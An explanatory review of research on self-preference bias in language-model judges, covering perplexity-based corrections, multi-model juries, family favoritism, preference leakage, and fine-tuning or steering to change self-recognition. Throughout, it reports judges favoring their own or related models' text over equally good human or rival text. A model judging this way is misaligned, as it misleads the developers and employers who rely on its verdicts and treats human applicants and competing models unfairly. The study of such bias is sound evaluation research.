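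Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three people rate every answer on six criteria, and then used the same nine models as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also favored models of their own family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

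The bonuses are small but can change a ranking, because nearly all average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A bonus of about 0.02 is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a judge gives its own model 0.96 and a competitor 0.95, subtracting an estimated bonus of 0.02 lowers its own model's score to 0.94, below the competitor's. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the bonus wherever independent ratings exist.

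Their check on length shows why the human ratings matter. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the regression included the human ratings, because people had also rated the longer answers higher. A length penalty based on the judges' scores alone would have removed something that the human raters valued too. The regression can't show whether that was real quality or a bias that people share with the judges.

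The human ratings are also noisy, so they capture only part of the difference in quality between models. If a judge's own answers are better than their ratings indicate, the regression counts the extra quality as bias. Agreement between raters was modest by one standard measure (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from other families of models, the results were similar.

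A developer can subtract the own-model bonus without knowing its cause, but has to know who wrote each answer, and employers reading résumés usually lack that information. Language models wrote all the answers in this experiment, so estimating a general bonus for machine text would require human-written answers and another term in the regression.

### When predictable text is also better text

Perplexity doesn't require anyone to know the author, which makes it attractive for résumés and product listings. But a clear sentence is usually easier to predict than a muddled one, and spelling mistakes raise perplexity. If an estimate ignores quality, it combines two effects:

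$$\hat{c} = c + bk$$

Here c is the judge's own response to predictability, b is how much its score rises with quality, and k is how much quality changes on average with each point of perplexity. In the product example, suppose c is −0.04, b is 1 and k is −0.04. The estimate is then −0.08, twice the true bias. Subtracting it makes the human description win by 9.1 to 8.8, whereas subtracting the true bias would make the machine's description win by 8.4 to 8.3.

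Researchers can avoid this by estimating the perplexity coefficient among texts with the same human rating, much as Wataoka and Takahashi compared judges' choices with people's votes. The estimate then covers only the part of the preference that people don't share.

Wang and colleagues assume that perplexity should have no effect on relevance, but they concede that coherence may matter and that machine rewrites can be more pleasant to read. They suggest ignoring perplexity only when it falls below a threshold. This would remove the advantage of unusually smooth text without rewarding clumsy prose. It would also make the correction harder to exploit. With a coefficient of −0.08 and no threshold, a writer could add a few odd words that raise perplexity by 5 and lower the raw score by 0.2, and the corrected score would still rise by 0.2.

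A text's subject can affect its perplexity more than whether a human or a machine wrote it. Huang and colleagues measured average perplexities of 7.6 for human-written medical passages, 17.8 for machine-written financial ones and 31.1 for human-written financial ones. Applying the same correction to all three would raise the scores of the financial texts relative to the medical ones, whoever wrote them. This matters less when a judge compares two descriptions of the same product than when it scores essays on different topics.

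The companies behind closed models may not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, as with GPT-4 in Wataoka and Takahashi's analysis. Researchers can substitute another model's perplexity. In Huang and colleagues' data, machine text was more predictable than human text in all 12 collections, whether they measured it with a Llama or a Qwen model. A substitute may therefore work for a general liking for machine prose, but it can't measure how much more predictable a judge's own text is to that judge than to other models.

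Finally, a perplexity correction does not remove any separate effect of recognition. Suppose 0.3 of the machine description's 8.0 points came from the judge recognizing its own text. Even with the right coefficient of −0.04, the correction would leave those 0.3 points in, and the description would win 8.4 to 8.3 when it should lose 8.1 to 8.3. Judges may well give their own code such a bonus, since Pombal and colleagues found some self-preference even among the most predictable programs.

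When the author is known, one regression could estimate both effects:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma[\text{own text}] + c \cdot \text{PPL} + \epsilon$$

Here γ is the bonus a judge gives its own text over equally good and equally predictable text by others, so it can reflect only recognition, shared belief and any familiarity that perplexity misses. The data that Spiliopoulou and colleagues released could be used for a first estimate of γ with the Llama and Mistral judges, whose token probabilities anyone can calculate. But those judges showed little favoritism toward their own answers. A more informative test would use an open-weight judge that does favor itself, such as Llama 3.3 70B on the knowledge questions that Roytburg and colleagues used.

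## Does a jury of different models cancel the preference?

A jury doesn't change the texts or require an estimate of how strongly predictability affects a judge. How well its majority vote works depends on the direction of the jurors' biases and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three jurors vote independently on two equally good texts. One juror wrote the first text and picks it 80% of the time, while the other two have no preference. Those two both pick the first text in 25% of cases, which settles the vote. They disagree in 50% of cases, and then the biased juror decides. The majority therefore picks the first text with probability

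$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$$

Now suppose a language model wrote the first text, a person wrote the second, and all three jurors pick the machine's text 80% of the time. The majority picks it if all three do or if exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

This jury is more biased than any of its members, and a jury of five such models would pick the machine's text 94% of the time. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency most jurors share, which helps if they can spot the better text but does harm if they prefer machine-written text. The jurors' independence increases the bias, because if the three always voted alike, the majority would pick the machine's text only 80% of the time.

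A juror without a preference may be a good judge or may just be guessing. Suppose the biased juror always picks its own text, and compare two kinds of colleagues:

| The other two jurors | Jury picks the biased juror's text when it is better | Jury picks it when it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better text 80% of the time | 96% | 36% |
| Each tosses a coin | 75% | 75% |

Both pairs of fellow jurors reduce the bias, but only the good judges make the verdict depend on quality. If one juror picks a text with probability p and the other two choose at random, the majority picks it with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. An 80% preference for the juror's own text becomes 65%, so the bias falls from 30 points above chance to 15. But if the same juror identifies a clearly better text 90% of the time, the jury does so only 70% of the time, so that advantage over chance also halves, from 40 points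 to 20. A fall in measured bias therefore doesn't show that a jury judges better.

### Three small models instead of GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, combined three inexpensive models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each juror scored the answers separately. The researchers used the most common verdict for right-or-wrong questions, but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because the three jurors often gave three different scores.

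On three sets of factual questions, the jury agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4 did. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The jury's kappa was between 0.76 and 0.91, and GPT-4's was between 0.63 and 0.84. The jury also cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run.

Verga and colleagues looked for favoritism by comparing the accuracy each judge assigned to each model with the accuracy human raters assigned to it. On one set of harder questions, the jury's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5's. On another set, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. In a ranking of chatbots, GPT-4 also placed another version of GPT-4 second, while people had placed it fourth.

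These results support a jury as a remedy for the own-model premium, though GPT-4 was an easy judge to beat. On one set of questions, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. The judges' preferences could also have had little effect on the factual questions, because the judges were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer contained it. Models wrote all the answers, so a preference for machine-written text would have helped every candidate equally.

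### A committee that includes GPT-5

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal and colleagues tested a jury of stronger models on tasks with checkable answers. The jury had one member from each of five families and decided by majority vote whether an answer met each requirement. The table gives the bias ratio for each member's answers, first when that member judged alone and then when the full jury judged. A ratio above 1 means the judge or jury was extra lenient toward that model's failures.

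| Member | Programming, alone | Programming, committee | Instructions, alone | Instructions, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On programming, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On instructions, no change was statistically significant. Most of those ratios started close to 1, so the committee had little bias to remove.

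Much of the fall in GPT-5's ratio, from 20.15 to 4.18, seems to have come from the committee wrongly passing more of other models' failed tests, rather than from catching more of GPT-5's. Judging alone, GPT-5 wrongly passed 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs had failed, compared with 51% for Gemma, 58% for Llama, 17% for Claude and 8% for Qwen. If the five judges erred independently, their majority would wrongly pass about 8% of such tests. A ratio of 4.18 would then mean that the committee wrongly passed about a third of the tests that GPT-5's programs had failed, not much less than the 38% that GPT-5 passed by itself. This estimate is rough because the judges' errors were not independent.

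Three of the committee's five votes make a majority, so whenever it approved a program on a test that the program had failed, at least two models other than GPT-5 had voted to approve. GPT-5's recognition of its own code can't explain those votes, but mistakes that look right to several models can. Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence of such mistakes. They looked at tests that every model's program had failed, where the correct verdict was always "fail". The five judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they tended to approve the same broken programs.

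The ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 for Gemma and Llama fit this account. The committee was less than half as lenient toward their failures as toward those of other models, probably because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. A jury can remove one member's favoritism and still give an advantage to the model whose errors are hardest to see.

To find which features make a committee less biased, Pombal and colleagues also listed all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges and used a regression to relate each committee's bias to its size, its number of families and its members' average accuracy. They attribute the improvement mainly to accurate judges, and then to a variety of families. The regression doesn't support that conclusion, because its outcome is the average of the members' individual ratios before they vote, so it can't show the effect of voting.

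The coefficient for accuracy also has the opposite sign from the one the text implies. On programming it was +17.6, so a committee whose members were 10 percentage points more accurate had an average ratio about 1.8 higher. This is probably largely because GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge and the most biased. On instructions, higher accuracy and a larger number of families were both associated with slightly more bias. To learn which committees work best, researchers would need to rerun the analysis with each committee's own ratio as the outcome.

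A further test shows that a jury can hide the bias of models related to its members. The standard for the medical conversations was the majority verdict of five models, including GPT-oss-120B, which had a ratio of 1.00 by that standard. When the researchers removed its vote, its ratio rose to 1.26. GPT-5's ratio also rose, from 1.54 to 1.67, although GPT-5 had never been part of the standard.

### How many independent votes does a jury have?

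The earlier arithmetic assumed that the jurors vote independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct.

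Kohli then measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula cannot exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas we would expect nine independent judges to all be wrong on fewer than one.

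The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did almost as well alone, at 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone beat the jury by 84.2% to 77.7%. Comparing the jury with the best single judge is demanding, since a user needs correct answers to identify that judge in advance. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but the reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors coincide slightly more.

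Choosing jurors from different developers may not solve the problem. In Kohli's data, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. A jury with only the best model from each family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full jury of nine.

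*SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from variety in a jury that checked labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. All 21 combinations of model and prompt were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although together they did better than any single one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open-weight judges choosing between two answers were worth 3.51 independent votes. In one of its samples, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs, and a preference looked statistically significant when every vote was counted as separate evidence but not when each pair was counted once.

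These figures all come from tasks with known answers, so they measure shared mistakes, not a shared preference for machine-written text. The two problems call for different remedies. When jurors make the same mistakes, some of their votes are redundant, and a more varied jury would have fewer redundant votes. But if all the jurors favor machine-written text, they would reach the wrong verdict even if their votes were perfectly independent.

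### The résumé experiment

Xu and colleagues tested a jury on choices between a model's text and a person's, where a preference shared by the judges should matter most. In their résumé experiment, the models wrote each new summary from the rest of the résumé, and the judges saw only the model's summary and the person's.

The new summaries could be preferred because they contain more information. In one example, the applicant had written about wanting a customer service job and having a friendly attitude, while GPT-4 Turbo's version mentioned a university degree, two languages and high customer satisfaction ratings. The statistical adjustment for quality only partly accounts for such differences.

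Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which the models were told to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing anything. After the same adjustment, GPT-4o's preference for its own version fell from 82 points with the newly written summaries to about 49. Llama 3.3 70B's preference fell from 79 to 69, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 64. Extra content may explain a good part of GPT-4o's preference, but wording seems to account for most of the other two models' preference.

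They tried two remedies on the newly written summaries. One was an instruction to focus only on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés. The other was a majority vote among the judge and two much smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the adjusted preference for the judge's own summary over the human one, in percentage points. The last row gives the calculated result of replacing the small models with two coin tosses.

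| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Judge told to ignore authorship | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin tosses (calculated) | 41 | 40 | 36 |

The paper's table shows that the vote reduced the bias by 60–71%, but the instruction reduced it by more than half only for Llama. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's preference by 26% and DeepSeek's by 17%, so GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80 times in 100. The paper's conclusion therefore overstates the instruction's effect when it says that both remedies cut the bias by more than half.

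### Diversity or noise?

Noise is a more likely explanation for the vote's success than the diversity of the models, which Xu and colleagues credit. The two small models seem to have chosen almost at random. The researchers used a regression to predict each model's choices from who wrote the summary and from measured features of the text. It predicted the choices of the three large judges very well, with a pseudo-R² between 0.87 and 0.92, where 0 means no better than guessing, but the values for the small models were only 0.005 and 0.059. The small models could have been responding to some quality that the regression missed, but models this small are unlikely to have noticed something the large ones overlooked.

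The vote reduced the bias by even more than two independent coin tosses would, which may look like a sign of real judgement. There is a simpler explanation. The large judge's vote counts only when the two small models disagree. If the small models ignore the content, the remaining bias is therefore

$$\text{bias of the jury} = \text{bias of the judge} \times \text{share of pairs on which the small models disagree}$$

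Two models voting at random would disagree half the time, but two that both tend to pick the first summary disagree less often, so they overrule the large judge more often. The results in the table would follow if the small models gave the same verdict on 60–71% of the pairs, which is plausible for two models from the same family. Alternatively, they may have slightly preferred the human summaries. Their separate votes would show which explanation is right.

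This jury would reduce the bias, but an employer who used it would make worse decisions. If the small models ignored the content and disagreed on 37% of pairs, as GPT-4o's figures would imply, GPT-4o would decide only 37% of the cases. If GPT-4o alone could pick a clearly stronger applicant 95% of the time, the jury would do so about 67% of the time. A coin toss would remove the bias entirely, but it would be useless for hiring because it ignores the content of the applications.

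A fair test would replace the small models with capable ones from other developers, and include pairs where people agree that one applicant's summary is better. If the jury then favored the machine's text less and still picked the better summary, the improvement would be due to the diversity of its models.

### Was self-recognition the right target?

Xu and colleagues designed both remedies to counter self-recognition, and chose the small models expecting those models to be worse at it. They did not measure whether any of the models could recognize its own summaries, and relied on earlier studies for the link between recognition and preference.

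Their own results are evidence against recognition as the main cause. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for its own summaries over human ones. If it had favored them because it recognized them, it should also have favored them over summaries by other models. After the adjustment for quality, it preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by 18 points and had no significant preference between its own and Llama's. Llama showed no significant preference against either competitor. DeepSeek favored its own summaries over the other models' by 12 to 16 points, compared with 72 points over human text.

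The choice of jurors doesn't fit the self-recognition theory either. If the problem were that GPT-4o recognizes its own summary, any other model could join it on the jury, and a strong one such as DeepSeek would work as well as a weak one. Weak jurors are necessary only if strong ones would also favor GPT-4o's summary. A shared preference would have that effect, and Laurito and colleagues found it with product descriptions.

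If strong models shared a taste for machine-written text, a jury of them would strengthen the preference. After adjustment, the three large judges choose their own summaries over human ones 91%, 90% and 86% of the time. If they favored one another's summaries over human ones just as often and voted independently, their majority would choose the machine's summary about 97% of the time.

The instruction to ignore authorship is harder to interpret. It told the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, not whether the judge itself had, and to concentrate on content. Llama's large response shows that a sentence in the prompt can considerably weaken a judge's preference, but not that the judge had been recognizing who wrote the text. The focus on content could also have made it pay less attention to polished phrasing.

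### Relatives on the jury

When models compete only with one another, the makeup of the jury can favor one of them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts. Each judge assessed every pairing of the four families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge assessed its own answers, so any favoritism was toward other models in its family.

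Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the support available from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three, so the family preference was 7.6 points. If we instead compare each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge favors its family by 16 points and the Yi judge shows no bias. Those results mostly reflect answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

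| Family | Extra support from the related judge, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 |

The family preference averaged 6.7 points, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length, style and human verdicts on some of the same pairs. This may be an underestimate, because the judges gave contradictory verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points. However, those pairs are not a representative sample, because more consistent judges contribute more of them.

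Predictability probably explains part of the preference. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from a model in the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the effect of family shrank by 61% but remained significant. They point out that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, since something else could make a related model's text both easier to predict and more appealing.

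In 18.5% of comparisons, a jury with one member related to one of the candidates reached a different verdict from a balanced jury of all four families. Favoritism is only part of the reason, because any change of jurors alters some verdicts. Removing one family from a balanced jury changed 2.2% to 13.4% of verdicts.

Balance works because the jury includes one model related to each candidate, and the two preferences roughly cancel. A developer comparing chatbots can arrange this, or can leave out models related to either candidate. But a jury can't be balanced this way when one of the candidates is a person, because every model on it is at least distantly related to the machine and none is related to the human writer.

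### Models trained on a juror's output

A juror may also be related to a model it judges without anyone knowing, because developers often train new models on text written by existing ones, and the new models may pick up the older models' habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favors a "student" trained on the judge's own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from versions without chat training so that the students would not already have learned from another chatbot. The three original models then judged pairs of students.

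Their score measures how much a student's win rate rises when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average of the two is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher than that, so GPT-4o's score is 20%. The researchers calculated this score for both teachers in a pair and took the mean.

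| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The teachers could not easily tell which texts their students had written, so recognition probably does not explain the effect. Li and colleagues attribute it to style, format and wording that the student picks up from its teacher. The effect grew with the share of the student's training text that came from the teacher, and it was strongest in the smallest students. The researchers suggest that small models learn little from their training except such surface features.

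The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were near zero. Both models disagreed with Gemini about whose student was better, but they hardly disagreed with each other. One explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences despite coming from different companies. If so, a jury of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini would be less diverse than it looks, with two votes for one set of preferences and one for another.

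Keeping a candidate's relatives off the jury is therefore harder than checking developers' names. Companies rarely disclose which models' output they trained on, so an outsider can't know which candidates were trained on a juror's output. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each candidate is to each juror. A candidate that is unusually predictable to one juror may be its relative, even if the connection is undocumented.

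### Choosing jurors by how they vote

Selecting jurors by their behavior is more reliable. An employer or developer could collect a few hundred pairs of texts on which people have already voted, and measure how much more often each model chooses the machine's text than people do. Models that choose it only slightly more often, and that also identify the better text, make good jurors even if two of them come from the same company. The second requirement excludes models that match people's rate only because they guess.

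If every capable model shows a large excess, only jurors with a different taste can correct it, which in practice means people. One person is not enough. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people chose them 36% of the time. If jurors voted independently at these rates, the results would be:

| Jury | Chooses GPT-4's description |
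|---|---|
| Three models | 97% |
| Three models, with a person deciding whenever they disagree | 81% |
| Two models and one person | 86% |
| One model and two people | 54% |
| Three people | 30% |

Calling in a person only when the models disagree takes the least human effort of the mixed arrangements, because the person would see about 29% of the pairs. But it can't correct the 70% of cases in which all three models choose the machine's description, and models that share a preference will often be unanimous. It would be better to use the same effort to have people judge a random sample of the pairs, including the unanimous ones, because that would show how far the jury departs from human judgement.

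## Can a judge be trained or steered not to favor its own text?

A developer who can retrain the judge or edit its internal activity while it runs can try to change the judge itself, which juries, statistical corrections and rewrites leave unchanged. Most such attempts have focused on self-recognition because, in a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, models trained to recognize their own text also came to prefer it.

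### Training models to recognize their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human summaries. Each model was then shown its own summary and one by a person or another model, and was asked either which it had written or which it preferred. Its score is the average probability it gave its own summary across both orders of presentation. A score of 0.5 means that the model couldn't recognize its own text or had no preference for it, depending on the question.

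GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 for recognition and 0.91 for preference on CNN. The other two models scored fairly close to 0.5. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama's 63% of the time, so quality probably explains only part of GPT-4's preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a small set of examples. Each example showed two summaries of an article, and the correct answer was the number of the model's own summary. Control versions learned to answer other questions about the same kind of pair, such as which summary was longer. Two more controls were trained, one to answer "1" every time and the other to answer at random. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 after training on CNN articles.

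| Training task | CNN recognition | CNN preference | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
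| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every row, the two scores for a collection are nearly equal. On a graph, they lie close to a straight line, and the control versions lie on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but say the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

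The evidence comes mainly from GPT-3.5. According to the paper's text, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% accuracy after training, but its table lists recognition scores for Llama 2 of 0.45 on XSUM and 0.59 on CNN, even when it was trained on articles from the same collection.

### Did any version lose the ability?

Panickssery and colleagues report that fine-tuning both increased and decreased self-recognition, but they never trained a model to recognize its own text less. The decreases were by-products, mostly of the control tasks. They were also too large to count as a loss of recognition. A model that can't tell the summaries apart should score 0.5, but the version trained on length scored 0.17 on CNN. It consistently attributed its own summary to someone else and consistently preferred the other summary.

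Only the last two controls brought both scores to 0.5. Their verdicts changed every time the order of the summaries changed, so these versions stopped favoring their own text only because they were choosing by position instead of judging the summaries. The experiment therefore can't show that a working judge would become fairer if it lost the ability to recognize its own text.

The straight line also has a simpler explanation. The prompts for all the tasks had the same opening instruction, layout and two possible answers. A model that has learned from hundreds of examples to pick the longer summary may keep doing so when the question changes. Its recognition and preference scores would then match without either causing the other. This would explain why the controls for length and vowels lie on the line even though they learned nothing about authorship.

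A habit of this kind should matter less when the model rates one summary at a time from 1 to 5. Panickssery and colleagues also tested this, dividing the model's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for that summary and the one it was compared with. After GPT-3.5 had learned to recognize its own XSUM summaries, this share rose from 0.53 to 0.75 against human summaries, so the training did affect its ratings. Against GPT-4's summaries, the share rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

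These shares imply that the trained model rated GPT-4's summaries about 2.7 times as high as the human ones. It could hardly distinguish its own summaries from GPT-4's when given them one at a time, but it could distinguish its own from human ones. Training the model to recognize its own text seems to have strengthened its preference for machine-written text at least as much as its preference for its own.

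Panickssery and colleagues also tested the reverse explanation, that a model recognizes its summaries because they are better. They had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models'. Without the runs that damaged the writing, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference, so better writing can't explain the higher scores.

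The test doesn't rule out the quality heuristic, in which a judge claims as its own whichever text it already likes. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found that, even without special training, models' answers about which text they wrote were closely related to their answers about which text they preferred. Across models, recognition scores accounted for 61–89% of the variation in preference scores when the models compared two texts.

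A separate experiment changed the authorship labels shown to the judge but not the text. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. For CNN summaries, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Information about authorship can evidently change a verdict, at least when a label supplies it. Panickssery and colleagues suggested altering the text to disrupt recognition, and Mahbub and Feng later did this with synonyms.

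### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

In a test closer to how judges are ordinarily used, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* trained three models to recognize their own text and then had them rank many models' answers to 805 everyday instructions. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven training setups. The models ranked answers rather than picking "1" or "2", so a simple answering habit is a less likely explanation for these shifts.

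The researchers also trained judges to claim text they hadn't written. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's text and then ranked it 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B and ranked it 0.33 places higher. The researchers conclude that the preference follows believed authorship, because a preference based on style alone should not have moved to another model's text.

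But a judge trained to pick out Qwen's text might rank that text higher even if the training never called it the judge's own. Researchers could test this by training the judge to pick Qwen's text in answer to a neutral question, such as which text came from "writer B". If Qwen's text rose just as far in the ranking, labeling it as the judge's own would not be needed to explain the rise.

These experiments strengthened or redirected recognition. They suggest that training for recognition can make a judge less fair, but they are not evidence that reducing recognition below its natural level would make it fairer.

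Ordinary training also seems to teach models to recognize their own text. G. and Lindsey compared the released intermediate versions of OLMo-3 32B, an open model. The base version, which had learned only to predict text, was no more certain when reading its own writing than when reading other models'. After training on example conversations, the model was more certain when reading its own writing, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended this difference to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it slightly. A developer who suppressed recognition early might therefore have to do so again after later training.

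### Steering a model's claims of authorship

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model runs. Its permanent parameters stay the same:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength, with a negative value for subtraction. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations over examples with some behavior and subtracting the average over examples without it. Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when a model labels a text as its own and (1, 1) when it labels a text as not its own. The difference is (2, 0), and subtracting it from the first average gives the second.

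Ackerman and Panickssery built their vector for Llama3-8b-Instruct from 290 pairs of machine-written and human texts whose authorship the model had judged correctly. They removed the parts of the vector that reflected only the form of the answer, such as "yes" or "no". At the most effective layers, the vector could make the model claim or deny authorship of every text, whoever had written it.

They also erased the direction, which removes however much of it the activations contain:

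$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

where v has length 1. Erasing it at the point where the model answers cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, and had no effect on unrelated tasks. Erasing it from the texts did much less. The model became less confident in the right answer in only 53–58% of trials, when 50% would be expected by chance. It probably has other ways to recognize its writing, so removing this one direction wouldn't reliably prevent recognition.

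Making a judge deny authorship could also introduce a new bias. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave lower scores to work labeled as another model's. A steered judge that mistakes its own text for another model's might score it too low.

It is also unclear how specific the direction is to the model itself. People wrote all the contrasting texts, and the texts that activated the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, like typical chatbot answers. Unpleasant or technically complex texts activated it least. If subtracting the vector reduced a judge's preference for its own text over a person's, it might do so by weakening a preference for chatbot prose in general. Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model only who wrote each text, not which was better, so the effect on preference remains untested.

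### Steering the verdict itself

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered the preference directly. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on which summary was better. When Llama picked its own summary, the choice counted as deserved self-preference if the majority agreed and undeserved if it didn't. In other cases, Llama and the majority both picked GPT-3.5's summary.

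The researchers made one kind of vector by averaging Llama's activations over unbiased verdicts and subtracting the average over biased ones. They made the other kind by starting from biased verdicts and adjusting the vector step by step so that Llama became more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary and less likely to choose its own. They made both kinds with and without labels showing which summary was Llama's.

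For comparison, they tried warning the model about self-preference in the prompt, and they tried direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer was the majority's verdict. The table gives the share of Llama's verdicts that each method changed. A good method would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two.

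| Method | Undeserved self-preference | Deserved self-preference | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, with labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, with labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
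| Always picking GPT-3.5 (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

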